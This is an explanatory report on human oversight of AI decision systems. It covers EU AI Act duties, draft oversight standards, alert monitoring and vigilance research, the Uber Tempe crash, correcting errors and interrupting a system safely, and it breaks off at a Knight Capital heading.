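The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where people need one most. Suspects keep some protection under Article 26(10), which bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material.

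### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties as the EU adopted them in 2024. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. For the agency, competence would presumably include being able to read a payslip, and training would cover the system's known weaknesses. A caseworker has authority if she can change a refusal without asking the manager whose budget would pay the claim. Support should include enough time to check each claim properly.

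IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes how teams asked to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show that someone holds the role, but not that the person is trained or has the power to overrule the system.

Paragraph 1 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for using the system. This gives the software company some influence over the agency's staffing. If the instructions call for a caseworker to check every refusal, the agency has to find 30 hours of staff time a day for it. Paragraph 3 lets the agency organise its own resources for such measures, so it can choose who does the checking and when.

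The agency must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is not always long enough for an auditor. If someone asks in December why the system refused a claim in March, the agency may have lawfully deleted the record, unless the agency or another law had set a longer period.

If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, paragraph 5 requires it to suspend use and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

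Under paragraph 11, the agency must tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Data protection law has separate rules on human involvement in automated decisions, which already apply.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The note on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. The benefits agency would make about 17,000 wrong decisions in those 16 months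 if it made 50 each working day.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every amended passage, and there are none in that article. The July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the wording of the duty to assign competent, trained and empowered people is also unchanged.

The original Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under recital 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, they now need only take measures to support the development of that literacy. The overseer of a high-risk system must still have the necessary training, but a colleague who uses the system's output without overseeing it may now get less training.

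The amendments could also narrow the reach of Article 14 for products. Recital 7 explains a tighter definition of "safety component", which leaves out AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, so fewer embedded systems will count as high-risk. Recital 5 lets the Commission limit particular requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Those requirements could include human oversight, which the recital neither singles out nor exempts.

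Recital 2 gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. The standards are voluntary, but companies rely on them to know what the law requires, which helps explain the postponement.

### Presumption of conformity

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write a standard and then assesses the result, as it explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. If the standard is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. If a provider follows that standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

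A provider can ignore the standard and show in some other way that its system complies. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities, so an authority that doubts a system built to the standard has to show what is wrong with it. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard.

The standard can thereby settle what a vague duty means in practice. For example, two possible standards could address the same duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. One could ask the software company to display a warning each morning. The company would then benefit from the presumption even if caseworkers missed 45 of the 50 daily errors. The other could ask the company to slip known errors into a test queue and show that trained caseworkers catch at least 60 percent of them. Caseworkers would then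 miss no more than 20 of the daily errors, provided that they worked as carefully on ordinary days as in the test.

The standard matters even more for a benefits system because no outside body has to inspect the system before launch. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including public benefits (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The software company would therefore compare its own product with the standard and declare that it complies, though authorities could still investigate later.

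Under Article 40, the presumption covers the requirements for high-risk systems, such as Article 14, but only as far as the standard deals with them. It doesn't cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, so the agency couldn't justify using an untrained overseer by pointing out that its supplier had followed the standard.

### The draft standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards organisations, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Its draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. According to the abstract on the German standards institute DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

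The full text costs at least €105.20 from DIN, but the table of contents is free. The table below matches clause titles from DIN's copy with the parts of Article 14 on the same subjects. A title gives only the subject of a clause, so the last column lists questions to check against the full text.

| Article 14 | Titles in the draft on the same subject | A question for the full text |
|---|---|---|
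| Measures left to the deployer, 14(3) | "Conditions for deployer-implemented measures and documentation"; "Limitations on residual risk" | When may the software company leave a check to caseworkers? |
| Monitoring, 14(4)(a) | "Continuous monitoring measures"; "Alert-triggered intervention measures" | Does a benefits system need an alarm as well as a screen? |
| Automation bias, 14(4)(b) | "Awareness of automation bias"; "Testing for automation bias" | Who takes the test, and what result is good enough? |
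| Interpretation, 14(4)(c) | "Output interpretation support for designated persons" | Does the caseworker need the reasons for each refusal? |
| Setting aside or changing an output, 14(4)(d) | "Disregard"; "Override"; "Reverse" | For how long must a caseworker be able to undo a decision? |
| Stopping, 14(4)(e) | "Safe state transition" | What happens to claims that the system has half finished? |
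| Two-person check, 14(5) | "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" | May the second reviewer see the first one's verdict? |

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review. In the ordinary sense of these words, an overseer at a screen monitors continuously, an alarm that refusals have doubled triggers an intervention, and a check of 50 random claims the next day is a retrospective review. Only the first two could stop a wrong refusal before it takes effect, so it matters a great deal whether a provider may choose retrospective review alone.

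Article 14 of the Act requires a way to stop the system but doesn't set a time limit. A clause on "Reaction timeframe" concerns this gap. It might set a limit, give a method for choosing one, or only require that one be written down. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with a car's emergency braking. A clause on "Overload and conflict" could be relevant to an overseer with 1,000 claims to watch.

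The public enquiry, which invited comments on the draft, ran until 7 October 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page still listed the document as a draft in mid-November, and CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced an outcome. Until they finish the standard and the Commission publishes a reference to it, following the draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity. Following it may still be sensible preparation, though the final version may differ.

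#### The international draft

The two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, also have a draft standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42105. According to its stated scope, it gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems, which it calls human oversight (ISO/IEC, 2025). It applies to all types of organisation and to the whole life cycle of a system, so it would address the agency as well as its supplier. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on keeping AI systems controllable. Unlike the scope of prEN 18229-3, its scope doesn't mention requirements.

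National standards bodies began a twelve-week ballot on the ISO/IEC draft on 24 November 2025. The German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026, and the draft is on sale in Germany. The Serbian standards institute still listed it at the ballot stage in April 2026.

A finished international standard would not automatically give a presumption of conformity in the EU. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, for the Act's article on quality management and found it unsuitable, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. ISO/IEC 42105 could still help the agency organise its caseworkers, a task that European standards for providers mostly don't cover. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources.

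### Should standards bodies decide?

If a standard can determine how many wrong refusals a caseworker may miss, the people who write it are making a decision about other people's rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how AI standards are written. It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because they are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016. It also objected that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents.

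The European Commission (2025) had already answered some of these points that January. It acknowledged that the public can't see the minutes and lists of participants, but said that the experts who take part can.

In its longer reply of February 2026, the Commission described standardisation as a private activity that is market-driven and based on consensus. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law but don't vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament and member states can formally object to one after it has been cited. Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself in some circumstances, for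 example where standards neglect fundamental rights and no suitable one is expected to be cited, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

On openness, the Commission replied that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and so are not part of EU law, and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone from a member country of CEN and CENELEC can comment during a public enquiry, even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

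On the complaint of corporate dominance, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the complaint but doesn't settle it, because an "independent" may be a consultant, and the complainants wanted to know whom consultants work for. A head count also shows little about who has the time to write the text. The Commission concedes that groups representing consumers, workers and others struggle with the long processes and the cost of taking part, even with EU grants. It considers a central role for industry reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

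The Commission's power to reject a standard guards against standards that contradict the Act, but it is a weaker safeguard when the Act permits several answers. The Commission says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the text satisfies the law. For example, a morning warning and a test with a 60 percent catch rate might both satisfy a duty to help people "remain aware" of automation bias, and the committee would then choose between them.

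In a letter published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission's president that closed minutes and membership were significant issues because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The Court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of finished and approved standards, but it did not decide whether the documents behind them must be disclosed too.

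Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. Anjinho still made several suggestions for more openness, and two days later the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) highlighted that request. The public enquiry on the human oversight standard had ended seven weeks earlier.

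## How do people monitor an AI system, and review and correct its outputs?

An agency can correct a wrong decision only after somebody notices it. Noticing an error usually starts with a log of what the system did. Software or a person watches for certain signals and raises an alert. A caseworker then opens the claim and changes the decision if it is wrong. Afterwards, the agency has to tell the claimant and deal with the cause of the error.

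### What the system records

The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a companion draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, which entered its enquiry stage in May 2026. The logging draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Suppose the agency's system imports new payslips at midnight, and one night the import fails. The log should record the missing import, because otherwise the next morning's refusals for lack of evidence would look like ordinary refusals.

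Under the draft's definition of traceability, a provider or an authority should be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system ran as the version on the market does, within its intended purpose. A benefits agency needs more than this, because a system that misreads yearly incomes could pass such a check if it had the same fault when the company sold it.

The agency should therefore also record the figures the system used for each claim, the software version, and what the caseworker did with the result. It has to store the system's decision separately from the caseworker's, because if an override erases the original output, nobody can later work out the catch rate.

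In many cases, the AI Act lets a deployer delete logs after six months. The draft is stricter where harm is irreversible, and requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. An eviction can come long after the refusal that led to it, so the agency might have to keep its logs for years. However, a large store of people's income records is a privacy risk.

### Signals worth watching

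The most direct signal is the error rate, but the agency can measure it only if someone works out the right answer for a sample of claims, and small samples are noisy. Suppose a caseworker checks 50 random claims from the previous day each morning. At the usual error rate of 5 percent, she will find two or three wrong decisions on average, but about one day in ten she will find five or more by chance. An alarm set at five would therefore give a false alarm about every other week. If the true error rate doubled, the alarm would still fail to go off on about four days in ten.

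Adding up a week's checks works much better. With 250 claims checked, an alarm set at 19 errors would go off falsely about one week in twenty and detect a doubled error rate about nine times in ten. But by the end of that week, the doubled rate would already have produced 250 extra wrong decisions.

Drift in the inputs can show up sooner. It means that incoming claims no longer resemble those the provider used to build and test the system. For example, the number of claims a day that include a yearly income statement might rise from 20 to 80 after the tax year ends. The overseer can see this on the first day, without knowing whether any decision was wrong, and can have a caseworker read those claims first. However, watching for drift doesn't help the overseer find errors that the system has made at the same rate since it was installed.

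Complaints arrive later, but they often come with evidence attached, such as a payslip that shows the right income.

The override rate, meaning the share of decisions that caseworkers change, is the hardest signal to interpret. If it falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the software company may have improved the system, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the files. The agency can find out which by having a second person recheck some of the decisions the caseworkers did not change.

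### From an alarm to a caseworker

These signals describe the system as a whole. To find individual errors without reading every claim, the agency could add software that flags suspicious decisions, such as a refusal where the income figure doesn't fit the pay period. Suppose the software flags 80 percent of the 50 wrong decisions and 10 percent of the 950 right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
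|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right decisions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or 30 percent, are for wrong decisions. The alarm falsely flags just one in ten correct decisions, but correct decisions are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so false alerts outnumber real ones.

The alarm is still useful, because checking its 135 alerts at six minutes each takes 13.5 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000 claims. If the caseworkers recognise every error they see, checking the alerts takes about 20 minutes per error found.

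Making the alarm more sensitive soon adds more review work than it is worth. Suppose a new setting flags 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 20 percent of the right ones. The agency would then get 235 alerts, 45 of them for wrong decisions. The extra 100 alerts would take ten hours to review and contain five errors, the same rate the agency would find by opening claims at random.

Improving the system also lowers the share of alerts that are correct. If the software company cut the errors from 50 a day to 10, the same alarm would flag eight wrong decisions and 99 right ones. Only 7 percent of the alerts would flag actual errors, and a caseworker could check a dozen without finding one. Claimants would be much better off, but the caseworker would have less reason to take the next alert seriously.

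Computer security teams already work under these conditions. Their monitoring software collects unusual network traffic into alerts that analysts have to investigate one by one. Most of these alerts are false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, in which people stop responding properly because there are too many alerts, among the ways human control can fail.

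#### The errors that the alarm misses

Ten errors remain among the 865 unflagged claims. If a caseworker checks 20 of these claims at random each day, she will find an error about once every four days. She will find none in almost one week out of three.

These checks are a very inefficient way to catch errors, taking nearly nine hours of work for each one. The agency still needs them because they are the only way to learn what the alarm misses. If the alarm stopped flagging claims, all 50 errors would be among the unflagged claims, and the same 20 checks would find about one error a day. The agency could notice that within a week or two.

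#### Where alerts go

Alerts about a single claim should go to a caseworker, and alerts about the whole system to the overseer, who can suspend it. The agency also has to decide whether to hold a flagged decision until someone has read it.

Whether flagged decisions wait for review matters most when the agency is short of staff. One caseworker can check 75 claims a day, which leaves 60 of the day's 135 alerts unread. If those decisions are held until someone reads them, 300 claimants will be in the queue by Friday evening. Otherwise, 60 unread decisions go out every day, about 18 of them wrong.

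### Why people miss rare errors

An overseer told to watch an AI system carefully has the kind of task that psychologists have studied since the Second World War. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British commissioned Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why radar operators in aircraft were missing German submarines.

Mackworth had people watch or listen for occasional brief signals over a long period, and found that they detected fewer after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A benefits agency would therefore do better to rotate the people overseeing its AI system every half hour than to urge them to stay alert. Researchers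 have since found similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, so a poor attitude to work is probably not the main cause.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, that if nobody can watch effectively for a rare fault for more than about half an hour, an automatic alarm has to detect it. But someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators won't watch an alarm closely if it has worked well for a long time. If the agency's alarm failed, the caseworkers would see an unusually short queue and might not suspect a fault.

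Bainbridge doubted the usual remedy of making operators keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She accepted that some systems need "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing lights confuse people. The agency could have a simple rule that warns the overseer whenever there are fewer than 50 alerts in a day.

She also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to contain. Similarly, if the agency's system guessed the pay period whenever a payslip didn't state one, the claims would go through and nobody would find out that the information was missing. A system that sent those claims back to a caseworker would be more annoying but much easier to monitor.

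Bainbridge's most serious irony is that organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. This applies only partly to the benefits agency. A caseworker with six minutes and the right documents can often decide a claim better than the system can, but she can't decide 1,000 a day, so the agency's problem is mostly a lack of time. The irony applies more fully where the system's judgement is better than the checker's.

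#### When almost everything is right

Unlike an overseer who watches a screen, a caseworker who opens files one at a time looks at each claim, but she expects it to be fine. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1 percent of bags contained a target as when 50 percent did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that was present either about half the time or much less often. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them apart from other objects, but they were much more inclined to answer that the target was absent. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The true figure may be smaller, because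 small studies tended to find the biggest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

In the agency, about 30 percent of flagged claims are wrong, compared with about 1 percent of unflagged ones. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which miss rates rose from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent as targets became rarer, so the caseworker is most likely to miss an error in the random check. If she missed 40 percent of the errors in her sample, she would find one about every seven days instead of every four, and the agency would overestimate how well its alarm works. The effect could be weaker in an office, because reading a payslip is slower and more deliberate than searching an image.

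Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, and calls the effect hard to reduce.

Feedback has mixed results. It helped Mackworth's observers keep up their performance over time, but Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. This is probably because hearing "correct, nothing there" dozens of times in a row teaches people how rare the targets are. Feedback after a block of trials had no clear effect, though all of that evidence comes from one publication.

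Researchers also disagree about whether people miss rare signals because they become more reluctant to report what they see or because they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, favour the second explanation, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. Klein and Feltmate point out that the two are hard to separate in the data, because someone who is daydreaming and someone who has become very cautious about reporting both report nothing. They expect several causes to operate at once. At the agency, breaks would help a caseworker whose mind wanders, but one who has stopped expecting errors needs to see more of them.

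### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

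| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
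| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber's engineers suppressed braking for one second because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the car didn't warn her during that second, even though a sound would not have caused a dangerous manoeuvre. When the alert finally came, the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian.

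The operator could have prevented the crash without an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. But the operator had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log contained no input from her at that time.

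The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Months of uneventful trips had probably convinced her that she didn't need to watch. The vigilance experiments, in which attention fades after half an hour of watching, explain her behaviour less well, because the show was already streaming before the car reached the public road.

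Uber had also weakened the other protections. The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, the factory braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. It reasoned that a new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs.

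Each car had a camera pointing at the operator in the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, inadequate risk assessment and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

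### Changing a decision

The information on the screen determines how quickly a caseworker at the benefits agency can judge an alert. If the screen shows only "refuse" and a score, she has to decide the claim from the beginning. She can spot the mistake in seconds if the screen shows the system's income figure next to the payslip and explains that the figure doesn't fit the pay period. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

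The caseworker then confirms the refusal or overrides it, and records her reason. A fixed list of reasons, such as "wrong pay period" or "missing document", makes it possible to count them later. A free text box is useful for faults nobody has thought of yet.

Adding a second reviewer helps with some mistakes but not others. Manheim and Homewood distinguish between reviewers who miss an error because they are fallible and reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise it. A second caseworker may well notice a payslip that a tired colleague overlooked. But if neither knows how the rules treat self-employed income, both will approve the same wrong refusal.

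If the decision has already gone out, the agency has to reverse it. It writes to the claimant, pays the arrears and starts the regular payments. It must also inform everyone else who received the original decision. For example, a housing office that stopped the claimant's rent support because of the refusal won't restart it just because the agency has corrected its own database. The agency can reliably inform every recipient only if its log includes where each decision went.

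### Appeals and the people who don't appeal

A claimant can also start a review by appealing. Someone with the power to change the decision, preferably not the person who approved it, then reads the file and the claimant's evidence. If the claimant wins, the agency reverses the refusal.

Appeals correct only the cases of people who make them. Suppose a software update causes the system to treat some yearly incomes as monthly ones, and six people wrongly lose their benefits each working day. After 60 working days, 360 people have lost them. If one in ten appeals and every appeal succeeds, the agency will have corrected 36 cases. The other 324 people are still without benefits, and the system continues to wrongly cut off six more each working day.

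After the first few successful appeals, the agency should search for every claim with the same fault. If the log contains the income figure and the pay period for each claim, a search might produce 500 possible cases, which caseworkers can check in 50 hours. Without those details, caseworkers would have to reread all 18,000 refusals from those 60 days, which would take 1,800 hours. The agency should then contact the people it finds without waiting for them to complain.

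### Correcting the cause

The fault itself remains until someone changes the system. The agency probably can't retrain it, but it can send every claim with a yearly income statement to a caseworker until the software company repairs the fault. At 20 such claims a day, this takes two hours. The company should then test the repaired version on old claims with known answers, including ones that don't involve yearly incomes, because a repair can cause new errors.

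The company also has to correct the data it uses to retrain the system. If it trains the next version on past decisions that include the 324 uncorrected refusals, that version will learn to repeat the mistake. Manheim and Homewood warn that feedback can mask errors in this way, and cite predictive policing as an example. Police who patrol where they made arrests before will make more arrests there, which makes the original prediction look right.

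Organisations may also prefer not to look for the cause. Searching for similar cases could cost the agency a great deal in arrears, while paying only the few people who appeal costs little. Manheim and Homewood note that firms have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to search hard for them, and suggest that external review may be necessary. They also see a public-policy argument against letting organisations keep accidents secret, since others could learn from them.

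An organisation that corrects only individual cases can miss others, as Uber did with its operators before the Tempe crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it usually checked on an operator after a report about that person, and it did not introduce regular monitoring that would have caught the others.

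After the crash, Uber changed the conditions that had made it possible. It put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It kept Volvo's collision warning and braking on, and rewrote its own software to keep track of an object's past positions and allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the one-second suppression of braking and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

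## What does it take to interrupt an AI system safely?

Repairing a faulty AI system can take weeks, and the system will keep making the same mistake while it stays on. The overseer may therefore have to interrupt it long before anyone knows how to fix it. A stop button alone is not enough, because the system has to stop before the harm occurs, and somebody has to deal with the work it leaves unfinished.

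### The parts of a stop

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, defines a controller as an authorised person or other external agent that controls a system. The benefits agency's overseer is a controller, and so is a separate program that suspends the system when refusals double.

A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. The agency's system might have one control point that pauses new decisions and another that holds outgoing letters. The span of control is the set of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose. An overseer who wants to stop wrong refusals from reaching claimants needs both control points, because if she can only pause decisions, the refusals already in the queue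 will still go out.

Taking over a set of control points is called engagement of control, and releasing them is called disengagement. Together they make up a transfer of control. A transfer changes who can act on the system but not what the system is doing, so an overseer who wants to interrupt the system still has to pause it after taking over.

Controlling an AI system takes time, energy and materials, and it also affects the outside world. If the agency's system handles 1,000 claims in seven and a half hours, a one-hour pause delays about 133 claimants, even when the pause is justified.

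The aim of interrupting an AI system is to bring it into a safe state without unwanted consequences or loss of control. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a system can be in a safe state even if it isn't working correctly. In its example, a system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay, and this failure alone doesn't make the state unsafe. That definition may suit a bank, but at a benefits agency a wrong refusal is the consequence that the overseer wants to prevent. ISO/IEC also counts uncertain states as unsafe, so an overseer who can't tell whether the system has stopped should assume that it hasn't.

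A system is controllable if it can show its state to the controller and can accept and carry out instructions.

### A handover, step by step

Suppose a scheduling program normally starts each batch of claims at the agency. At eleven o'clock the overseer sees that refusals have doubled.

1. She checks the system's state. The screen shows 80 refusals in the past hour instead of the usual 40, and the time of the last update.
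2. She chooses her span of control, which is the pause on new decisions and the hold on letters.
3. She requests control. The scheduler releases both control points, and the screen confirms that she now has them.
4. She presses pause. The system finishes the claim it is working on and doesn't start another.
5. She checks that the number of decisions has stopped rising and that no letters are leaving.
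6. Once someone has dealt with the fault, she returns control to the scheduler and checks that it has started the next batch.

ISO/IEC warns that there can be uncertainty on both sides of a transfer. On the system's side, the screen may be ten minutes out of date, or the connection may drop just after the overseer presses pause, so she can't tell whether the instruction arrived. On the human side, she may believe the pause also holds the letters. Two people can also each think the other is in control. If the overseer goes to lunch and asks a caseworker to "keep an eye on it", the caseworker may not realise that stopping the system is now her job. A screen that always names the current controller would prevent this.

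When a system fails to reach the intended state, ISO/IEC suggests that it can return to its original state and then retry or stay there. This doesn't help much if the original state is the faulty one, so the agency needs a second way to stop the refusals, such as a phone call to the print room. The second way shouldn't depend on the same network as the first, because ISO/IEC lists a lost connection as one cause of an "out of control state", in which a system can't receive or carry out instructions.

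### The time budget

Before a stop takes effect, someone has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. They have to do all of this before the harm occurs.

Suppose the agency's system is sending a yearly notice to everyone who receives benefits, one letter every two seconds. Because of a fault, the letters tell people their payments have ended. The overseer takes 50 seconds to notice, 40 to understand what is wrong and 10 to decide to stop the system, which takes another 20 seconds to stop. By then two minutes have passed and 60 wrong letters have gone out. If she also needs five minutes to get her manager's permission, the number rises to 210.

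Training the overseer to notice the fault twice as fast would stop about a dozen letters from going out. Holding every letter for ten minutes before it leaves would stop all 60, with eight minutes to spare, and recipients would hardly notice the delay. Where an organisation can delay harm like this, doing so will often help more than trying to speed up the overseer.

An outage at Google on 12 June 2025 shows how long the last stage can take, even for experts. A fault in the software that checks customers' usage limits disrupted services around the world. According to Google's incident report, quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. But the "red button" to switch off the faulty part was not ready until about 25 minutes after the start, and rolling it out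 everywhere took until minute 40. Acting on the diagnosis therefore took three quarters of the time. Google might have saved 15 minutes if the button had existed beforehand.

### How quickly drivers take over

A driver has much less time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from an automated car after a warning or a critical event on the road. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres.

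Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups and conditions. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they probably took longer because they had the time. In studies that compared short and long time budgets, people with the longer budget took 1.35 seconds more on average. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore have been able to do it faster.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. They took over about 1.4 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the warning than when it was only visual, though this comparison is based on five or fewer studies.

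These takeover times end when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, so even a driver who jerks the wheel in a panic counts as having taken over. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that found that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another that considered ten seconds adequate.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define the "takeover buffer" as the time budget minus the takeover time. In the Tempe crash, the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, so a driver with the average takeover time would have had a buffer of about minus 2.5 seconds. Liang and colleagues want the buffer to be positive but small, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

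They also warn against designing for the average driver. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a car that gave everyone 2.72 seconds would leave many people without enough time.

Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained to expect trouble, so they would be a poor guide to how the public would respond. These figures don't show how long an overseer needs to make sense of an odd refusal rate, which is a different kind of task from taking hold of a steering wheel.

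### Knight Capital

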